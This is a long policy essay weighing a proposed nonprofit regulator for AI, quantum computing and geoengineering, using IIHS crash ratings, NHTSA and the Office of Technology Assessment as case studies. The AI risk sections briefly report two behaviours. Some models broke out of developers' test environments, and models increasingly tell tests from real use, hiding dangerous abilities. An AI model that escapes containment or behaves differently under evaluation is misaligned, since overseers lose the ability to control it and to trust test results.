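# Should There Be a Dedicated Regulator for Emerging Technologies, and What Should It Do?

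## What a regulator for emerging technologies would do

A regulator for emerging technologies would deal with the risks of technologies too new for settled rules, such as artificial intelligence (AI), quantum computing and geoengineering. Some proposals would create a government agency that could keep a product off the market. Others would create an organisation funded by industry, or a nonprofit watchdog that could examine and report but not compel anyone to change. One of the broadest proposals came from Kevin Frazier, then a law professor at St. Thomas University in Florida, in an October 2023 essay for The Regulatory Review, *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*. Frazier wanted an "emerging risk regulator" (ERR) to cover all three technologies, modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit that crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings.

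Frazier thinks emerging technologies threaten harms that are larger, likelier and harder to undo than those agencies usually handle, so punishing a firm afterwards comes too late. He argues that the public needs rules written in advance that require safety measures industry has not yet adopted. American agencies once made such rules, and he cites the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as an example. Since then, courts have cut agencies' discretion, successive presidents have put rulemaking under closer White House review, and many members of Congress have sought more control over it. Frazier expects judges would suspend and then overturn even a very ambitious new agency's rules, and he sees little chance of this changing for years or decades.

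He would therefore build public demand for safer products first and work on the law later. A nonprofit could start testing without a statute, before the next generation of products came out. It would publish the results in terms that buyers understand and make the tests harder as products improved. Buyers would pay for safer products, firms would compete on safety, and the government could eventually write into law what much of the industry already did.

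This argument takes its history from Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), whose account is more mixed than Frazier's use of it suggests. They do find that NHTSA retreated. Until 1974 it forced new safety technology on carmakers. By the mid-1980s, after serious defeats in court, it had mostly turned to recalling defective cars, and when it returned to making rules, around 2000, it largely required equipment that carmakers were already installing. They think such deference may have led to deaths in the case of airbags. But they call the change adaptation rather than failure, and they note that other scholars, using government-wide data, dispute that rulemaking has stalled at all. They also list the agency's own five-star crash ratings among the tools it still uses freely. The legal obstacles are thus a decent reason to prefer testing and publishing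 to binding rules, but a much weaker reason to prefer a nonprofit to an agency as the tester.

Another problem with the proposal is that a nonprofit cannot force companies to submit to testing, although Frazier writes that an ERR "would require" every entity that commercialises a risky technology to undergo a battery of exams. A nonprofit can crash-test cars because anyone can buy one, but it cannot buy an AI model that is still inside its developer's laboratory, or a company's plan to spray particles into the stratosphere. If the ERR tests only what is already on sale, it gives up much of the foresight that motivated it. If it needs a legislature to grant it powers, it has to wait for a statute, which it was meant to avoid. Frazier also leaves open which tests to use and how to report them. One early measure for cars was the repair bill after a low-speed crash. It is hard to think of an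 equally plain measure of the chance that an AI model helps somebody make a pathogen.

His other writing supplies some of the missing detail. A month before the essay, Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, proposed a testing body for AI alone and was open to making it public, private or a mixture. He and Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed an international version in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. By August 2026, he was an adjunct fellow at the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, and was making a distinction that the ERR essay had blurred. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) argued that private bodies may do research, set standards, test and audit, but that a decision that compels disclosure, punishes a company or keeps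 its product off the market should belong to a federal agency or take effect only after prompt independent review.

### How the three technologies cause harm

Artificial intelligence here means software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming or operating a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, sorts its harms into three groups: misuse, for fraud, cyberattacks and potentially weapons; malfunctions, such as giving false information; and side effects of wide use, such as effects on jobs. The person at fault may be a developer, a careless user or a criminal, and the victim is often a stranger to all of them, such as someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compiled records from an OECD incident monitor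 up to August 2026, which include harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. A developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose inner workings it has published for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control for good. By August 2026, Frazier could cite models that had broken out of their developers' test environments.

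A quantum computer processes information in quantum states, which allows it to solve certain mathematical problems far faster than an ordinary machine. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on some of those problems staying hard. *Five emerging technologies to act on now*, from the Centre for Future Generations, warns that hackers with a powerful enough quantum computer could attack the financial system and other critical infrastructure. Even if the machine's maker did nothing wrong, someone could use it to read the secrets of anyone who still relied on the old encryption. Nobody could reverse the harm, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. The defence is to switch beforehand to post-quantum cryptography, which consists of encryption and signature methods meant to withstand such attacks. That job falls to banks, ministries and software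 firms far more than to the quantum industry. AI has made the switch more urgent. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US government said AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum methods. A regulator that monitored only quantum computers would have missed these discoveries because they came from AI companies.

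Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate. Its most disputed form, solar geoengineering, would cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight into space, for example with particles in the stratosphere. A government, or conceivably a company, could do it, and everybody would live with the result, including people in countries that had objected. The Centre for Future Generations lists global conflict and damage to ecosystems and the ozone layer among the dangers. Even if nobody ever uses it, politicians who believe that a cheap remedy exists may cut emissions less, a concern that the environmental lawyer Edward Parson mentions in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. A small trial would be easy to reverse, because the particles drop out of the stratosphere within a year or two. But if the world relied on them for decades while greenhouse gases kept building up, and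 the supply then stopped, the planet would warm very fast.

These differences matter for Frazier's mechanism because car buyers study crash ratings to protect themselves, whereas most of the people these three technologies could hurt are not customers, and some customers intend harm. Frazier conceded part of this in his piece on the benchmarking consortium, noting that crashes are immediate, visible and familiar, while harms from AI may build up over years and baffle even experts. Published ratings could still sway a hospital or a bank that would bear the loss from a faulty product. They would not sway a fraudster, and a solar geoengineering programme might have no retail buyers.

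### Tasks a body can be given

In 2026, Frazier complained that proposals for AI put very different functions under one appealing label. There are about eight of these functions.

- Watching for new risks means looking for dangers before they hurt anyone. Once a year the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program makes insurers put numbers on attacks that have never happened, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. AI Frontiers, in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests adapting the exercise to AI.
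- Setting standards means writing down what a product must do, or how to measure whether it is safe. NHTSA requires that the batteries of electric cars do not leak, come loose or electrify rescuers. It asked for views in 1991, proposed a rule in 1998 and issued it in 2010, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*.
- Testing means trying the product out, ideally before users get it. In 2025 several AI companies tested new models, could not rule out that these would help novices develop biological weapons, and added safeguards before release.
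- Publishing results puts the findings in front of buyers, voters and legislators. NHTSA's star ratings are an example.
- Investigating incidents means finding out why something went wrong. In civil aviation this extends to failures that killed nobody.
- Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator has approved it. Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, wants a compulsory check of this sort for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.
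- Ordering corrections means making a firm repair or withdraw something already in use, as in a car recall.
- Encouraging safety measures means offering a reward for them. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *AI Doesn't Need a Regulator, It Needs a Referee* sets out a bargain in which a company whose models match the industry's best practice on some category of risk escapes liability for it under state law.

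A nonprofit needs only money and expertise to monitor and test technologies, publish its findings and draft voluntary standards, but licensing and compulsory corrections require a law. Investigation is harder to classify because an outsider can learn a lot from a wrecked car, whereas the evidence of an AI incident is in a company's own logs, and the company normally decides who reads them.

Legal force does not guarantee results, though. Mashaw and Harfst found that recalls had no demonstrable effect on overall road safety, even though NHTSA had recalled more vehicles than dealers sold new in the years just before they wrote.

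### Acting too early or too late

A body with all eight tasks would still have to decide when to act. The British scholar David Collingridge set out the problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments could change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify or design the change. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and some groups have an interest in keeping it as it is. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change, and applies both to generative AI, which spread widely before many of its risks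 were apparent.

Attempts to control technology have sometimes succeeded, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they are all futile. Parson reviewed several decades of cases, including nuclear power, which Collingridge had thought the clearest example of his dilemma. The one large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, has a projected death toll of zero. Regulators never understood every way in which a reactor could fail, but they managed because the plants were few, technically competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle, so engineers could keep adding layers of protection. In other cases, the technology was new but the harm was familiar, such as a pollutant whose chemistry scientists already knew. Parson admits that a few decades may be too short a trial for disasters that are meant to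 be very rare.

His hard cases are technologies whose harm depends on how people choose to use a flexible capability, and those where one name covers many different activities. He puts both AI and climate engineering in the second group. Quantum code-breaking looks more tractable by the same criteria, since experts know how it would work and have a remedy before a capable machine exists. AI is probably the hardest case, and more testing may reduce ignorance about its risks less than it should. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

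*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma insurmountable. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised keeping several technical options open, preferring those whose mistakes are cheap and quick to correct, and scrutinising decisions long after they are made. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers two ways out: rules flexible enough to change with the evidence, or early attempts to predict where a technology may lead. Parson would go further and have governments impose some controls early, under deep uncertainty, then let technically competent bodies tighten or loosen them later. He accepts that this shifts some authority from elected decision-makers to experts.

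Frazier's ERR would help with only one side of the dilemma. It could find out sooner what a product does, but if a firm saw the results and carried on anyway, the ERR would have to rely on pressure from the firm's customers.

### Capture

Giving experts more discretion worsens the problem of regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because an agency depends on the industry for information, may recruit from it, and can come to see problems as the industry does. *The New Administrative Landscape Needs You*, in Miami Law Magazine, gives an example of such "cognitive capture" at NHTSA, which had absorbed the car industry's norm of testing one factor at a time. The agency left out of its analysis any case in which a car had hit a guard rail before going into the water, because a second factor was involved. A single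 dominant expert can do similar damage. Genus and Stirling cite the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings established a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

Groups that agree on little else about AI fear regulatory capture. The Cato Institute (2026) argued in July that the power to decide when a model is safe enough to release will probably lead to capture, and complained that under the current US process nobody knows what would make a withheld model safe enough. AEI, in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, fears that licensing would come to protect established companies from newcomers. It prefers to let lawsuits over actual harm shape industry standards, though it grants that this is slower and messier. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, warns in *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* of weak national standards that companies write for themselves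 and that stop states from passing stricter ones.

Funders can pressure a watchdog even if it is a nonprofit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is funded by insurers, and *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier 2024) observes that they benefit from safer cars because they receive fewer claims. Frazier hoped insurers would also fund his proposed AI consortium if a market for AI insurance formed. Otherwise, he suggested a trust set up by the largest AI companies and modeled on Meta's Oversight Board, or funding through the Federal Reserve, which is how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau avoids the yearly budget vote in Congress. A trust would spare the consortium some bargaining, but the money would still come from the companies being tested. Those companies would also compete with the consortium for staff, and could offer higher salaries and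 better computers.

A title such as "regulator" or "institute" is a poor guide to how a body works, so it helps to ask the same five questions about every body, existing or proposed. What are its tasks? Who pays for it, and do they gain or lose when it finds a fault? Can its staff examine finished products, unreleased products, or the company's internal records? What can it compel, and who can overrule it? What has it changed, in products or in conduct, that would not have changed anyway? The last question is the hardest to answer, even with half a century of data. Death rates on American roads have fallen dramatically since NHTSA was created in 1966, but Mashaw and Harfst report that, in its own research, the agency attributes much of the decline to causes other than safety technology.

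## Crash tests and ratings by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

Carmakers have repeatedly redesigned their models to do better in IIHS tests, even though IIHS cannot order them to. That record is the main evidence for Frazier's proposal. How strongly it supports a similar body for other technologies depends on why carmakers responded and how many lives the tests saved.

Three insurance associations founded the institute in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*, and for its first ten years it mostly supported other organisations' work on road safety. In 1969 William Haddon, who had been the first federal road safety chief, took over and turned it into a research body. It opened a crash laboratory in Virginia in 1992 and published its first crash-test ratings in 1995. IIHS says insurers and their associations fund all its work. More than 100 companies contribute, and IIHS's *Membership*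 puts their share of American private car liability premiums at 94%. This breadth probably helps, because an insurer that funded crash tests by itself would reduce its competitors' claims as well as its own. When nearly the whole market contributes, few competitors benefit without paying.

The institute crashes each car under conditions it has set in advance, rates it good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and publishes the result. Cars that do best across several tests earn a Top Safety Pick award or the more demanding Top Safety Pick+. Once almost every model passes a test, the institute makes the test harder or adds another.

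### The small overlap test

By 2012 nearly every new car earned a good rating in the institute's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier, but drivers of those cars were still dying in frontal crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them were "small overlap" crashes, where only the front corner strikes another car, a tree or a pole. The impact often misses the strong rails at the front of the car that normally absorb the energy, so the cabin takes most of it.

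The institute therefore designed a test of the car's front corner. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version I)* (2012) specifies that the car hits a rigid barrier five feet high at 64.4 km/h (40 mph), plus or minus 1 km/h. The barrier overlaps 25% of the car's width, plus or minus one percentage point. A belted dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat.

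IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2012) divides the scoring into three parts:

- **Injury.** Sensors in the dummy take 29 measurements, which the engineers group into four body regions. The worst result in a region sets the rating for that region. For the head, one of the measures is an index calculated from how violently the head accelerates. A score up to 560 is good, up to 700 acceptable and up to 840 marginal. The middle figure, 700, is a published reference value for significant injury.
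- **Restraint.** Engineers watch high-speed film of the dummy and hand out demerits. A head that slides partly off the airbag costs one demerit, and a head that barely touches it costs two. A car with no more than one demerit is good and a car with six is poor. If a door opens, the car gets a poor rating for this part automatically.
- **Structure.** Engineers measure how far ten points around the driver have moved towards the seat.

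The structural score adds to the dummy's readings, which show only whether a driver of one body size in one seating position would be hurt. If the dashboard is pushed far into the cabin, a shorter or taller driver could be badly injured in a crash that produced good dummy readings.

The first results, in August 2012, were bad for some expensive brands. Claims Journal (2012) reported that of 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars, only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good and the Infiniti G acceptable. Four were marginal, and the Mercedes C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models were poor. In the Lincoln MKZ, which was rated marginal, the dummy's head missed the front airbag completely.

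Carmakers responded quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). They usually strengthened the cabin with a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness. About 10% of the vehicles tested were rated good when the programme began, and virtually all were by 2023. Because no other organisation ran this test, it is unusually clear that carmakers were responding to the institute's.

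### Ratings and deaths

*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, a study co-written by the institute's director of statistical services, Eric Teoh, examined whether drivers of vehicles with better small overlap ratings die less often. It divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the type and weight of the vehicle, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Compared with drivers of poor-rated vehicles, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die and drivers of acceptable-rated vehicles were 11% less likely. The step from acceptable to good, which carmakers work hard for, therefore made almost no measurable difference. The 5% reduction for marginal-rated vehicles was not statistically significant.

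These numbers probably understate the test's effect in the crashes it simulates. Federal records do not identify small overlap crashes, so Teoh counted every frontal crash, including many for which the redesign was irrelevant. Collision Repair reported a 6% reduction across crashes of all kinds. However, a model recently redesigned for one test may also be safer for other reasons, and the adjustments would not account for all of them.

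Other tests show a similar pattern, but the size of the effect varies widely. IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) found that drivers of vehicles rated good had a 70% lower risk of death in left-side crashes than drivers of vehicles rated poor. Every vehicle in that analysis had side airbags, so the airbags alone cannot explain the difference. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found a clear trend for the original frontal test, but it was not uniform across vehicle groups or significant in all of them.

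A rating also becomes less informative as cars improve. In *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, at least three-quarters of the vehicles were in the good range on most measures, but the measures still predicted deaths. Ten centimetres less intrusion by the pillar between the front and back doors was associated with a 30% lower risk of driver death. A buyer who saw only a "good" rating would not have known about this difference. The institute introduced a tougher side test in 2021.

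The boldest claim for the whole programme comes from IIHS (2026), which estimated in June that improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers compared death rates in good-rated vehicles with those in lower-rated ones, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had never risen. This method is generous because it credits the institute with every car that moved up to good, including cars that carmakers would have improved anyway because of federal rules, lawsuits or competition. The institute also values those lives at $538 billion, a nearly 900-fold return on the $600 million it received from insurers, but that leaves out whatever carmakers spent on the redesigns and passed on to buyers.

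The programme would be a bargain for its funders even if the estimate were badly inflated. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the institute would still have saved about 4,800 lives at roughly $124,000 each, compared with a government valuation that works out at about $11 million a life.

### Good on one side only

Because the institute published its method, carmakers knew it would test the driver's side. In 2016 its engineers took seven small SUVs, all with good small overlap ratings, and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have been acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's structure came 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened.

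With the bumper covers off, the two sides of the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but still did much worse on the passenger's side, so nobody could have found the problem just by looking.

A small comparison in the same research makes it hard to attribute all of this to chance or the steering column. The engineers also ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both would have earned good ratings. IIHS attributes this to carmakers designing many models for a global market, since countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car. No other organisation ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had no such reason to strengthen both sides.

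David Zuby, then the institute's chief research officer, said it had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that meant fixing more models sooner, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. Starting with the driver's side also made sense because the passenger seat is often empty. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and the published rating did not cover protection on their side.

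The institute began testing the passenger's side as well in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. By that April, FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs in a new round of tests were rated good on that side. The gap in testing had lasted about five years, and the institute could close it easily because cars, unlike some AI models, do not behave differently when they are being tested.

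### Federal rules and recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has the legal powers that the institute lacks. Congress voted for it unanimously, and Mashaw and Harfst attribute its later retreat from forcing new technology largely to the courts. Carmakers could challenge a rule before anyone had tried to comply with it, and judges wanted real-world evidence that the required technology was practicable, which was scarce for technology not yet in wide use. NHTSA lost six of the ten cases about its rules between 1968 and 1978, including cases on antilock brakes and on "passive restraints", such as airbags, which protect people without their having to do anything.

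In the restraints case, the court threw out most of the rule but left in place its provision for a device that stopped the car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Safety advocates thought the device might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it.

Recalls met far less resistance. The same 1974 law made carmakers repair defects for free and doubled the fines. Courts let NHTSA order a recall once it had shown that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, even if it could not prove the cause or point to an injury. Because NHTSA kept losing over rules and winning over recalls, it did more recalls, although defects explain few crashes. In a 2008 federal survey, the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 2.4% of crashes.

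Even so, federal rules have probably saved many more people than ratings have. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* cites NHTSA's estimate of more than 600,000 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for 329,000 of those lives, and the number they saved each year rose from 800 to 6,000 after states let police ticket people who did not wear them. Like the institute's estimate, NHTSA's may be too high because carmakers might have fitted some of the equipment anyway. It also covers twice as many years, but it is more than twelve times as large.

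The rules also helped to create the demand that ratings rely on. Before 1966 carmakers seldom advertised safety, and Mashaw and Harfst think the airbag industry might have died out if NHTSA had not kept pressing for passive restraints. When the agency tried to drop the requirement in the early 1980s, the insurers who fund IIHS fought the move as far as the Supreme Court and won. Ford then chose to comply by fitting airbags, newspapers ran stories about drivers who had walked away from wrecks, and carmakers began to compete over the number of airbags they offered. This is a difficulty for Frazier's plan to build demand first and change the law later, because with airbags a binding rule came before most of the demand.

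Since then the two bodies have often worked together. For example, the institute dropped its roof-strength test in 2022, after federal standards had caught up.

Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car that is about to hit something, shows how much cooperation can achieve without a rule. The institute started rating these systems in 2013. In 2015 it and NHTSA got ten carmakers to promise to make them standard. Others joined, and the commitment reached in 2016 set a target of 2022. It eventually covered more than 99% of the market. No court could enforce it, but the head of NHTSA argued that such agreements could produce results three or four years sooner than a rule. He may have been right. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) cites a NHTSA figure that 90% of new cars now have some form of the technology.

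Congress still ordered a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the rule requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

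On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its stated reason, in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is that current systems still struggle at high speed and in low light. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 deadline stands for now. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance that includes insurers, calls the delay unnecessary. The voluntary promise put the equipment into almost every new car, but it did not secure the performance the rule requires, and carmakers do not yet have to meet that standard.

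Updates to NHTSA's own star ratings can be delayed in the same way. In September 2025 the agency delayed tougher criteria by a year after carmakers complained that it had not published the pedestrian test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

### When published ratings change behaviour

IIHS ratings work mainly because the people who read them want to protect themselves and their families. IIHS has also benefited from insurers' funding and from testing cars that anyone can buy. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the ratings' effect depends on readers' wish to protect themselves and their families.

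Suppose a stronger door adds $100 to the price of a car and saves the average buyer $150 in injury costs. Without a published test, the buyer has only the seller's word. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the claim is true, the door is worth $50 to her, so she doesn't buy it. If a test she trusts confirms the claim, the door is worth $150 to her, so she buys it.

Now suppose a softer bonnet also costs $100 but is worth $150 to pedestrians and only $5 to the buyer. The total benefit is $155, slightly more than the door's, but the buyer would lose $95. A better test wouldn't reduce her loss, because she can learn from a rating what the bonnet does, but the rating doesn't change who benefits.

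More generally, she buys a safety measure if

*b* + *ks* > *c*

where *b* is what it saves her, *s* is what it saves strangers, *c* is its price, and *k* is the share of the strangers' saving that she treats as her own. For the bonnet, *k* has to exceed 95/150, or about 63%. Few people are that generous to strangers. The law can raise *k*, though. If drivers had to pay in full for the pedestrians they injured, and insurers charged less for cars with soft bonnets, most of the $150 would come back to the buyer through her premium. Liability insurers already pay for some injuries to strangers, so the institute's funders have a reason to care about pedestrians even when car buyers do not.

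American road data roughly fit this reasoning. In *The Road to Transportation Justice*, Saylor reports NHTSA's estimate that the technologies it required saved more than 600,000 people inside cars and light trucks, but fewer than 3,000 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In 2016 pickups were still 158% more likely than cars to kill the occupants of a car they hit. Federal rules failed here as much as ratings did, so legal power alone does not protect strangers either. But Saylor doubts that ratings can provide the missing protection, because buyers choose big vehicles partly to protect themselves. The Acura RDX, an SUV, won the institute's highest award although it had struck a child-sized dummy at 20 mph in a braking test.

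Mashaw and Harfst give a purer example in radios that let cars signal their position and speed to each other. The first person to buy one gets no benefit, because no other car has one.

Whether ratings would push AI developers to make safer models depends on the harm. A law firm would pay for a model that invents fewer court cases, and a software company would pay for one that is less likely to delete its files. A tester can buy access to a released model and publish figures on both, although the developer may change the model a week later, which a carmaker cannot easily do to a car it has sold. Ratings would create little demand for models that refuse to help make a pathogen, because most customers would never ask for that help and gain almost nothing from the refusal. The few who would ask want the model that refuses least, and a detailed public rating could help them find it.

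Rating quantum computers would do little about code-breaking, because the machine's owner is not the person whose messages it exposes. Rating the encryption would make more sense. A bank that buys post-quantum software is in much the same position as a car buyer, because it is protecting its own records and cannot easily judge the software's quality. But its customers would bear part of the loss from a bad choice, so the bank might still spend too little unless it were liable to them.

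A release of particles into the stratosphere has almost none of the features that made crash ratings work. A company or government that paid for a release would receive only a small share of the cooling and of any damage. A laboratory could test the particles and the spraying equipment, but not what years of spraying would do to rainfall on another continent. No one could check the ratings afterwards as Teoh did, because he had nine years of crash records from a country where 39,254 people died on the roads in 2024 alone, while a large release would happen once, with no second Earth for comparison.

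## Advisory bodies that covered many technologies in the United States and Britain

Frazier wants one organisation to cover AI, quantum computing and geoengineering, whereas the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has only worked on road vehicles. The nearest American precedent for an organisation that broad is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on subjects from vaccines to missile defence between 1974 and 1995. OTA could not make rules or test products, but its history helps show whether one staff can understand many technologies and whether legislators will keep funding it.

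### How OTA worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 because its members felt too dependent on the president's experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the officials who testified about a new technology often came from the agencies that wanted money for it. OTA's job under the act was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

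A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policies and appointed its director. OTA could start a study only if a committee chair or the board asked for one, or if the director proposed it after consulting the board. The staff then recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, hired contractors for parts of the work, sent drafts for review and published a report. The report laid out options for Congress but did not recommend any.

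Banta and Behney (2009), who ran OTA's health programme, recall in *Office of Technology Assessment health program* that OTA's staff, rather than its panels, had the final say on a study. At the Institute of Medicine, the outside committee controlled the study and the staff answered to it. Banta and Behney think OTA's arrangement occasionally produced a stronger report.

OTA had better access to information than a nonprofit would. Federal agencies had to give it whatever data it asked for, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. But the act barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it had to rely on other people's evidence.

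The budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. For OTA's last decade, Congress capped the office's permanent staff at 143. That was very few people to cover farming, nuclear waste, computers in schools and police body armour, so OTA relied on outside experts. Its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) lists up to 1,500 outside advisers in some years and nearly 750 publications in total. This is good evidence that a small permanent staff can write about many fields, but weaker evidence about testing, which needs specialists and equipment all the time.

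### A report that changed Medicare

OTA's clearest effect on a decision came from a study of one vaccine. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, had excluded vaccines and other preventive care since 1965. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration licensed a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia, but the vaccine sold slowly.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *A Review of Selected Federal Vaccine and Immunization Policies* (1979) began as a background study by a congressional fellow. It compared how pneumococcal vaccination and treating the disease when it occurred would affect people's health and medical costs, and concluded that the vaccine was good value. Merck Sharp and Dohme, one of the manufacturers, put the report in a special cover, and its representatives carried it to every congressional office. Congress changed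 the law in December 1980, and from July 1981 Medicare paid the full cost of the vaccine, the first preventive technology it had covered.

At least one observer protested that Congress had picked the wrong vaccine, because the influenza vaccine was more effective and more important. OTA's staff agreed and published an analysis of that vaccine in 1981, and Congress eventually covered it too. Committees then asked for studies of other preventive services. Banta and Behney report that Medicare came to cover the services OTA found cost-effective but not the others, such as cholesterol screening.

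The original analysis was partly wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Update of Federal Activities Regarding the Use of Pneumococcal Vaccine* (1984) cited newer data suggesting that the bacterium caused about 10% of pneumonia, rather than the 15% OTA had assumed. Protection might also last less than the assumed eight years in elderly people. Free vaccination had not reached most of its intended recipients, with perhaps 20 to 25% of people over 65 vaccinated.

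The way the report reached Congress matters more for a body that deals with risk. Merck publicised the report because it had a vaccine to sell. A report that found a product dangerous would have no such promoter, and the manufacturer would probably lobby Congress against it. OTA also had few successes this clear. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* says they happened "occasionally".

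### Why Congress closed OTA

Critics most often complained that OTA was slow. A report could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress had sometimes already voted. OTA also offered briefings and testimony, which were faster, but the complaint persisted.

The most damaging charge was bias. In 1984 OTA published a study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of setting out to discredit the programme. OTA's director had three analysts review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them hostile to missile defence as well. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in Congress, later defended the study, saying OTA could see the technology would not work as claimed. He may well have been right, but in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms was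 still using the study to dismiss OTA's work in general, including reports unrelated to missiles.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and wanted to show they could cut their own spending. AIP (1995) reported that Senate leaders sought $200 million in savings from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. OTA accounted for less than 1% of that budget, but closing it would provide about 11% of the savings. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for that budget, praised OTA's staff as "good, solid professionals" and said that other agencies did the same work.

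Board members from both parties, led by the Republican chairman, Amo Houghton, fought to save OTA. One plan would have cut its budget by about a third and moved the rest into the Congressional Research Service. Senator Edward Kennedy thought they had come within a few votes of saving it. OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Its board, split evenly between the parties, had given it twelve loyal defenders in Congress, but the other 523 members had much less reason to know what it did.

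### What GAO has taken over

The argument that OTA duplicated other agencies looks weaker in hindsight. Many members of Congress expected its work to pass to the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its head at the time, Charles Bowsher, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that taking on OTA's job while his own budget was being cut was "not too feasible". GAO published its first technology assessment, on using biometrics at the border, in 2002 and had produced only 16 by April 2020.

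In 2019, with encouragement from Congress, GAO set up a separate science and technology team. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) describes the team's growth from 49 people to a projected 175, more than OTA ever had on its permanent staff. If GAO had already been doing OTA's work in 1995, Congress would probably not have needed to help build this team a quarter of a century later.

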